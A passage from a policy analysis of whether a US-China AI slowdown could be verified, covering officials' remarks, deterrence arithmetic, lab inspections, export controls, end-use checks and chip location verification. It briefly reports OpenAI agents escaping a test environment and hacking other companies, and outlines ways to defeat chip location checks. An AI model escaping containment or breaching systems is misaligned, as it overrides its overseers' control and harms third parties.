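Other members of Congress have made similar accusations. In April 2026, PBS quoted Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, describing "model extraction attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, as "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion and theft". The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish the foreign actors responsible. China's Foreign Ministry called the American claims groundless.

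If true, these accusations give some reason to expect cheating, but extraction breaks a company's terms of use, not a treaty. The State Department's annual arms control compliance reports, which have questioned China's record under the Biological Weapons Convention, are more relevant evidence, but the officials who distrust China on AI have not cited them.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said just before the Beijing summit that the talks were worth having (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). He expected limited results because the two countries still have to protect themselves from each other, but he thought they might agree on cyber standards. He had been more confident about verification, at least of hardware, while in office. In June 2025, responding to fears of smuggling, he said that server racks are so large that it is easy to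 confirm where they are.

### Keeping the lead

US officials talk about the American lead far more than about Chinese cheating. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," Bessent said at a *Wall Street Journal* event in mid-April 2026 (Miami Herald, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*). At the same event he put the lead at only three to six months (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

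Two days later, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana shared his concern about the shrinking lead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Banks's office. Kratsios told a Senate panel in September 2025 that the "comfortable" lead of 2020 had begun to "close significantly" by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025).

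Trump has the same priority. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month he agreed with Xi on an incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

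These officials have a good argument against a fixed cap. Suppose the two countries agreed not to build AI beyond the best current American level for a year. If Bessent's estimate is right, Chinese developers would reach that level within three to six months, and the United States would have no lead for the rest of the year. This would happen even if inspectors confirmed that both sides had complied.

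Negotiators could write the limit differently, for example by letting each country increase the scale of its training runs by the same percentage each year, which would roughly preserve the gap. But that would conflict with the equal right to develop AI that Beijing insists on.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that the country leading in AI would want a system of mutual warnings, in which both sides declare large training runs without limiting them. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he argues that a country expecting a lasting and decisive advantage from its lead has no reason to give its rival advance notice. The country behind might welcome such warnings.

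Bessent told CNBC in May that keeping the US lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, the United States has a reason to negotiate sooner, because it will have less to bargain with as its lead shrinks.

### How many officials say that cheating would go undetected?

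Trump, Vance, Bessent, Kratsios, the four senators and the two representatives all held office when they made these remarks, and none of them argued that the United States would be unable to detect Chinese cheating. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came closest, after he had left government. He said AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, but he did not say it would be impossible.

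Some member of Congress has probably made the stronger claim in a hearing, but the administration doesn't rely on it. Bessent's "won't pause" could be shorthand for that claim, since he was speaking at a public event with no time to discuss technical details such as power meters. His published words also fit the possibility that he never had to consider how to verify a pause, because he rejected one before anyone could ask.

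### How likely does detection have to be?

A government can deter cheating without being certain of catching it. Suppose China would gain 10 by breaking the limit but, if the United States caught it, would lose 40 through sanctions, reduced trade and an American rush to catch up. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters.

With a 10 percent chance of detection, China gains 10 and loses 4 on average, so cheating pays. With a 40 percent chance, it loses 16 on average and cheating doesn't pay. It breaks even at 10 divided by 40, or 25 percent. (This assumes that China keeps what it gained even after the United States catches it. If it had to delete the model, cheating would stop paying at 20 percent.)

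Bessent's claim that losing the AI race means "game over" implies that the gain from cheating is far more than 10 and would outweigh any penalty. If the gain were 100 and the penalty 40, even certain punishment would leave the cheater 60 ahead, so no chance of detection would be high enough to deter cheating. The United States would have the same reason to cheat, and Beijing would presumably realize that.

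A senator who thinks China can't be trusted might mean that Beijing would care less about being punished than the assumed penalty of 40 implies. If the penalty were only 12, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83 percent to deter cheating. Sullivan questions whether the United States could reach the 25 percent chance of detection required when the penalty is 40.

| Objection | Who has come closest to making it | Number in dispute | What could answer it |
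|---|---|---|---|
| China would not sign | Vance, Bessent, and Blumenthal in 2023 | None, because there would be no agreement to break | A formal offer, and Beijing's reply |
| China would sign and cheat | Blumenthal in 2026 | The 40 that China loses if caught | Penalties that both sides settle in advance |
| Nobody could detect the cheating | Sullivan, after leaving office | The 25 percent chance of detection | Trials of monitoring methods |
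| A deal would cost the US its lead | Trump, Bessent, Kratsios, Mast, Banks | The 10 that cheating gains, though a cap could cost the lead with no cheating at all | A limit that slows both countries equally |

Governments have argued about such numbers before. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

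If each inspection had a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret test, three inspections would have a 27 percent chance of catching it and seven would have a 52 percent chance. In the example, either number would be enough to deter cheating. If each inspection had only a 5 percent chance, the combined chances would be 14 and 30 percent, and only seven inspections would be enough. Daley argues that both governments' figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not technical measurements. Opponents of a deal can always describe the remaining doubt as proof that it can't be verified.

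The faster a developer can finish an AI training run, the less time inspectors have to catch it. Suppose inspectors came once a month and had a 10 percent chance each time of spotting a run above 10²⁶ operations. A site with 10,000 chips at a third of full speed would need most of a year, so it would face about 11 inspections and a 69 percent chance of discovery. A site with 100,000 chips would finish in five weeks and might face only one inspection, with a 10 percent chance of discovery. Daley warns that a system that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

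### The letter of July 2026

Employees of AI companies have been more willing than officials to treat detection as a practical problem. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later passed 1,300. Thezvi also cites a count that put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's.

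The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

The signatories wrote that AI may soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

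The signatories also did not name any tools or use the word "verification". But their request makes little sense without verification, since their reason for not slowing down alone is that rivals would carry on. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) cites experts who say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

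OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic cited its research on AI systems that improve themselves. The Center for American Progress quotes a later statement in which Anthropic asked the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

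Some engineers are already building verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm amodo, describes a pilot system that taps the network cables of a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of the work to check what the chips did. A startup called Lucid Computing runs test racks that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. One aim is to prove that a data centre is only answering users' questions, not training a model. Both firms stand to profit if governments want verification, and a pilot on a rack is far from a system that could withstand attempts by the Chinese or American state to defeat it.

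The administration does not seem to have answered the letter formally. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea two days later. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Congress was divided and inactive (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

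Kratsios gave the most direct reply on Fox News on 20 September, saying that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can just stop and doesn't need anyone to force it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported his remarks in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), which draws on Business Insider.

This does not address the signatories' point that no company can risk stopping alone. It is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's argument 12 days earlier that the United States can't stop because China won't, since a company could say the same about its competitors.

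Neither Trump nor Kratsios took up the request for research, which would not have committed the government to any slowdown. The administration has been more open to talking with Beijing. Kratsios said in the same interview that the two countries could have productive talks about avoiding shared risks. In early October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but wanted more cooperation with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). By November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models.

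### Inspectors inside the companies

If detection is the problem, the quickest solution may be human inspectors rather than new devices. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The United States and China would each send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

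Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so a company would mainly have to let inspectors read its files. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the files and flag anything suspicious.

Inspectors with this access could verify rules that can't be checked with satellites or power meters. If the two countries banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors could start with the jobs using the most computing power, ask what each was for, and measure how long AI agents worked without a person checking on them. If the agreement limited further training of finished models, inspectors could test a model before and after that training to see how much it had improved.

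In the detection example, inspectors like these could raise the chance of discovery well above 25 percent at any company they entered. A researcher could still hide some things by mislabeling a job or moving a conversation to a private phone. But a large training run involves many people and a lot of equipment, so it would be difficult to hide from a colleague at the next desk.

Choussat and Khoja argue that letting inspectors in would make little difference to the security of trade secrets, because states can already steal most of them. They say employees change companies, researchers share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and governments can hack networks or bribe insiders.

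This reply is unconvincing because an inspector with access to the whole code base would learn more than a spy who steals one document and has to guess what is missing. If American secrets leaked so freely, it would also be hard to explain why China is still behind. Blumenthal expects theft from mere talks, so by his reasoning this proposal would be far worse. National security secrets are at risk as well as commercial ones. Daley points out that records of chip use could show which data centres do national security work and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

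Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access. Its rival, now less certain, demands more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Better AI intensifies this cycle because it can extract more from the same records, including those inspectors took home years earlier. He would design the monitoring so that each side could confirm exactly what the other had collected, kept and passed on. Whole-lab inspection takes nearly the opposite approach, because it shows inspectors almost everything.

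To find hidden facilities, Choussat and Khoja would require the main chip makers to hand over production and sales records, compare the totals with the chips at declared sites, and use satellites and electricity data to look for the rest. This would work best for new chips. It would work less well for older chips, some of which Koopmanschap and Barten could not trace to an owner, and for chips that China makes itself, because Chinese companies would supply the records.

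A government that meant to cheat would use whichever route was safest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating at declared companies but only 20 percent at hidden sites, it would cheat at a hidden site, where the chance of detection is below the 25 percent threshold. Inspections at declared companies would still help, because a secret site would probably have fewer chips and fewer good engineers, so cheating there might gain only 6 instead of 10. The threshold would then fall to 15 percent, and a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough.

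Choussat and Khoja say that if a country refused inspections, its rival could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of its chip suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. This threat slightly undermines the proposal, because what inspectors learned would make sabotage easier.

The United States would also have to consent to inspections. It has let foreign inspectors into private American companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the 1998 law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress would probably want similar exceptions in an AI agreement. China would then want them too, and each government could keep inspectors out of the buildings that the other most wanted to see.

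Choussat and Khoja compare their plan with the inspections in which the United States and Russia counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors had a narrower job because they did not read the warhead designs. They also worked under treaties that both governments already wanted, whereas the Trump administration objects to the slowdown itself.

The two researchers accept that the obstacle is a lack of political will, and they expect a crisis to change that. They argue that China would have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed its own companies and offered mutual inspections. But this would require the United States to move first, which Vance and Bessent fear. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was already a small crisis of this kind. Two months later, Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to runaway AI and promised that his government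 would do nothing to stifle progress.

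## Why has Washington relied on export controls instead of mutual checks?

Choussat and Khoja would use export controls as a fallback if a country refused to admit inspectors. The US government has used them as its main policy on Chinese AI since October 2022, to try to limit how many good chips Chinese developers can get. As far as the public record shows, it has never asked Beijing to accept a limit on AI training and let Americans check it.

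### How the controls work

BIS decides which goods need an export licence, for which countries and for which buyers. It assesses AI chips mainly by total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more are in the most restricted group. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to stay below that threshold, scores about 2,400. BIS also controls the machines that make advanced chips and some of the work Americans may do for Chinese chip plants.

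Most of these chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so banning shipments from American ports would achieve little. The United States therefore uses its foreign direct product rules to claim jurisdiction over goods that foreign manufacturers make with American technology.

Licensing decisions also depend on the buyer and the purpose. According to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*, BIS generally approves sales to civilian users for civilian purposes. It usually refuses when the exporter knows that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters also need a licence to send almost anything American to organisations on BIS's Entity List. Kevin Kurland (2024), then the senior career official in export enforcement, told a Senate subcommittee that nearly 800 Chinese parties were on the list.

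The United States can fine an exporter who breaks the rules up to twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum, $252 million, for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. David Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, described that settlement to a House subcommittee but called the permitted fines too low to deter people.

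The break-even calculation for treaty cheating shows why he might be right. Suppose a trader buys $10 million worth of chips and resells them in Shenzhen for $15 million. The trader gains $5 million and risks a $20 million fine, so smuggling looks profitable to him if he thinks the chance of a fine is below 25 percent. If the chips sell for double what he paid, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

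### From the first chip rules to rented data centres

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rules by slowing the links between its chips and selling the slower versions to China. BIS closed that gap a year later and added more rules in April and December 2024. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled some model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officers not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

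US policy on selling chips to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 by requiring licences. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, on conditions meant to protect national security. Nobody would explain the conditions at first, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

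BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Previously, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. Under the new policy, it would review applications case by case if exporters met requirements on security, testing and production, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). By the May summit in Beijing, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

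An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100. At a third of full speed, 75,000 H200s would exceed the hypothetical treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. So Washington was willing to let a single Chinese company buy enough chips to train a model that an agreement might forbid.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Singapore-based Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

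A few days later, on 16 November, BIS released a rule on rented computing power. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an odd statement for an export control agency to make about its own regulation.

Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, counting linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.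 Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying American companies. The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after officials stopped enforcing it.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would need about four years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers with far too little computing power to break the hypothetical limit.

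Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### What Washington gains by acting alone

American officials rarely compare export controls with mutual checks, but their defence of the controls explains the preference. In August 2023 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, visited China and refused a request to remove some of them. "When it comes to matters of national security, there's no negotiation," she said afterwards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023). Controls suit that position because Washington can impose them without Beijing's agreement and without letting Chinese inspectors into American data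 centres. If the rules are too weak, BIS can tighten them within weeks, as it did after the Megaspeed affair.

An export licence shows what the United States allowed a company to receive, but not whether Alibaba, for example, is using its chips to recommend products to shoppers or to train a model that can design a pathogen. The controls also don't forbid Chinese developers from training such a model, so there is no such rule to verify.

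Export controls also can't reassure China about American AI, because they place no limits on American developers. Washington is also free to change them. BIS changed its chip rules every year from 2022 to 2026, sometimes to loosen them, so China has little reason to treat an American licence as a promise.

The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to Tang. This works a little like national technical means, since American officials can learn who is renting the chips without asking Beijing. This access may not last, because a Chinese developer can avoid the rule by moving its work to a data centre at home. Chinese companies held more than 41 percent of their country's AI chip market in 2025, according to Fudan University's analysis. American officials see much less of a training run on Huawei chips in Guizhou than of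 one on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

### How many chips get through?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers take into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The figures from court cases are smaller but firmer. Peters told the House subcommittee about prosecutions in Texas and Florida. In the Texas case, the Justice Department said a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In the Florida case, prosecutors said the defendants had sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China and tried to send more.

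The middle estimate of 140,000 is less than 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide in 2026. By that measure the controls hold back far more chips than they let through. But 140,000 H100s in one place, at a third of full speed, would pass 10²⁶ operations in under four weeks. Controls can therefore succeed at keeping China's total computing power down and still be a poor way to enforce a cap on single training runs. (Smugglers' customers are scattered, of course, and collecting that many chips at one site would be hard to hide.)

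Legal chip sales to China have been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that Chinese firms had bought some H200s but there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences his agency had granted. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that even small sales would help China's military.

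Enforcing export controls costs little by Washington's standards. Peters said his office had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and that the volume of abuse "plainly" outpaced its resources. Congress has considered bills to track chips after sale, including by having the chips transmit their location.

### American officials inside Chinese companies

BIS does have one way to see what happens to goods after they reach China, which it calls end-use checks. Its officers visit Chinese companies, sometimes before a shipment to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and sometimes afterwards to confirm that the American goods are there and that the company is using them as it said it would.

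The visits began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998, and by 2000 American officers had made a hundred of them, according to the Commerce Department. In April 2004 the two commerce ministries agreed on procedures. The American fact sheet, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), said the understanding resolved a "long-standing issue". The text is classified, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, so outsiders can't judge how it did so.

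Later documents describe part of the procedure. For listed goods worth more than $50,000, the Chinese buyer normally needs a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on who will use them and for what. BIS analysts then pick shipments that look risky. Visits in China need Chinese approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries American officers have up to five years. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of a House report, describes these limits.

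A company could show an officer its H200 AI chips on day 170 and sell them on day 181. Because of the 180-day limit, American officers could never ask to see them again under this procedure.

Former BIS officials told Export Compliance Daily that MOFCOM had often obstructed visits. Kurland said China had allowed no visits for more than two years before October 2022. Much of that period fell during the pandemic, when China let in few foreigners for any purpose.

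In October 2022 BIS changed its response to refused visits. Under the new policy, a foreign government has 60 days to arrange a visit. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which means more paperwork for American suppliers and the loss of licence exemptions. After another 60 days without a successful visit, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) acknowledges that a company may be at risk for reasons "outside of its own control", such as its government's refusal to cooperate.

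The policy was hard on the companies, and it worked. Che Pan of the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese organisations were asking American officials for visits. They had reason to worry, since Wuxi Biologics, which makes vaccine ingredients, had lost nearly $10 billion in market value after BIS listed two of its units as unverified in February 2022. After successful visits, BIS removed 25 parties from the list that December, and it removed 27 more Chinese ones in August 2023. Kurland counted more than 130 completed visits in China in the policy's first year, about five times the yearly average of international chemical weapons inspections there.

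The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) is less favorable. It covers checks after shipment in China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Checks after shipment | Exports for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

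According to Kurland, China allowed no visits at any point in the 2021 fiscal year, so either the 84 checks from that year were in Hong Kong or BIS opened them and never completed them. The averages understate the scrutiny of risky goods, because BIS chooses which exports to check and most are harmless.

Even so, the auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's records. Nobody had carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS had also failed to put Chinese parties on its watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the computer system can't send reminders.

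At a House hearing in 2026, lawmakers asked Peters whether China was delaying visits. He said he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for long periods, according to Lokmat Times. The audit is consistent with his answer, because the delays it documents were BIS's own.

### A precedent or a warning?

The best reason to call end-use checks a precedent is that Beijing has approved them, so China's doctrine of sovereignty clearly leaves some room for visits by American officials. For more than 25 years, on and off, these officials have visited Chinese factories and institutes to count equipment. When BIS removed the 27 companies in 2023, the Foreign Ministry said that both sides could settle concerns "on the basis of mutual respect", the Global Times reported. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reported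 that a senior American official was still praising China's cooperation a year later.

The arrangement would be a poor model for an AI agreement, though. Officers may inspect only goods that came from the United States, so they can't check a server full of Huawei chips. Even if they find the right Nvidia chips in the right building, they still don't know what the chips have been computing. MOFCOM can also stop the visits, as it did for more than two years.

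The deadlines are also too long. The two 60-day periods total 120 days, in which a site with 100,000 H100s running at a third of full speed could finish three forbidden training runs.

The 2022 policy worked because companies wanted American goods. American companies face no similar pressure to accept checks, because the 2004 understanding covers only American exports to China. If China's chip industry catches up, fewer companies will care about the Entity List. An AI treaty would have to give governments, as well as companies, a reason not to refuse checks.

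So the checks are a useful precedent on whether Beijing will let American officials into commercial sites when it has something to gain, but they are a warning on almost everything else. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman wanted tougher terms from China in 2024, and in June 2026 an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed a review of how reliable the checks are. Neither proposal would have offered China any access in return.

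### An accusation instead of an inquiry

Chinese developers can also benefit from American computing power without obtaining American chips, by training their models on the outputs of rival models. Huizenga called this technique, known as distillation, an attack. It is common, and it takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Before the May summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. On 8 September 2026, in the month of Xi's state visit, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models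 had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

The two governments could investigate a disagreement like this together. For example, an American company might have records of ten million answers that it gave to accounts it links to a Chinese laboratory. A neutral examiner could convert those records and the laboratory's training data into digital fingerprints and count the matches, so neither side would have to hand over its files. A high count would be hard to explain away, but a low count wouldn't clear the laboratory, because exact matching would miss rewritten answers.

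Neither government seems to have proposed anything like a joint inquiry, which would probably have been awkward for both. The American company would have to reveal how it identifies suspicious accounts, which would help future distillers avoid detection. The Chinese laboratory would have to open its training data to scrutiny, and a finding against it could lead to sanctions. Publishing an accusation avoids these risks but leaves the facts in dispute.

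### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials respond to the controls in nearly the same words each time. In October 2025, after BIS added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, MOFCOM accused the United States of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and imposing "long-arm jurisdiction". BIS also withdrew permission for three chip plants in China, listed under the names of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, to receive American equipment without individual licences. MOFCOM said selfishness had driven that decision.

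Beijing has also built its own export controls. It restricted exports of five critical metals in February 2025 and tightened licensing for rare earths in April. In late September, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Ten days later, MOFCOM announced its own 50 percent rule and, for the first time, claimed control over certain rare-earth goods outside China, as explained in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Trump and Xi agreed that autumn to suspend both governments' measures for a year. In June 2026, MOFCOM put ten American organisations on its export control list, according to CIRS's *Dual-Use Exports to the US Further Restricted* (2026).

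China has also held back from buying. Trump said in May 2026 that Beijing had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" in November.

Fudan University's analysis adds another reason, Chinese distrust of American checks. The January rule requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, and gives the US government a share of the revenue. Washington meant the testing to make the sales safer, but it raised fears in Beijing that Americans would tamper with the chips or install backdoors. A laboratory with technicians from both countries might have reassured both sides. The analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable" test of whether the two governments are sincere about AI, yet the governments kept chips out of their AI talks in September.

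China may eventually want the kind of access BIS has, to enforce its own export controls. Its 2020 Export Control Law requires officials to assess and verify the end users of controlled goods. It uses *hecha* (核查), the word for treaty verification, which does not appear in China's 2023 AI initiative. If Beijing licensed rare-earth magnets for an American motor factory on condition that none go into missiles, it would have the same reason to visit the factory as BIS has to visit a Chinese data centre. Washington would then have to decide whether to let Chinese officials in.

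## Could location checks on chips serve both governments?

A BIS officer has to inspect a chip in person to confirm where it is, and in China needs permission first. Since May 2025, members of Congress have been trying to require technical checks that would locate exported AI chips remotely. Any government could use the same technology, so location checks could in principle support an agreement between the United States and China. But Congress has designed them only for the United States to track chips it exports, and Beijing treated the idea as a threat almost as soon as it heard of it.

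### Timing a reply

The best-known method uses a landmark server, a computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in the chip, and sends back the result. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature means that this particular chip's key produced the answer. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an answer in advance.

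Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's signal after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most five each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least about 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look closer.

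This makes it cheap to show that a chip is outside China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers Singapore in 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or anywhere on the mainland. (Radio and laser links carry signals about half as fast again as fibre. A careful verifier would therefore allow 300 km per millisecond, which puts the chip within 1,500 km and still rules out Hainan.)

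Finding exactly where a chip is takes much more precision. Cables don't run straight, switches and the signing itself take time, and every unexplained millisecond adds 100 km to the search radius. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of London, and could easily contain both a declared data centre and a secret one.

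### Ways round the check, and what it misses

The simplest way for a smuggler to defeat the check is to disconnect the whole cluster from outside networks, so that its chips can't reply. The cluster could still train a model, because training needs fast links between chips but no outside connection. Investigators would know that the chips had stopped replying but not where they were.

A more ambitious smuggler could copy the secret key out of the chip. A small computer in Malaysia could then reply on time for a chip that was working in Shenzhen. Extracting a key takes a good laboratory, but Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. They could also try to break into the landmark server or alter the software that controls the chip.

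A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't need to fake their location, because the chips are in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power covers such rentals separately.

Location checks would help inspectors count chips. But even an accurate check doesn't show who owns a chip, who is using it or what it is computing, so inspectors would need other evidence for that.

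### Washington's plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends exploring location checks as a way to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". Kratsios told Bloomberg a few weeks later that officials were discussing software or physical changes to the chips.

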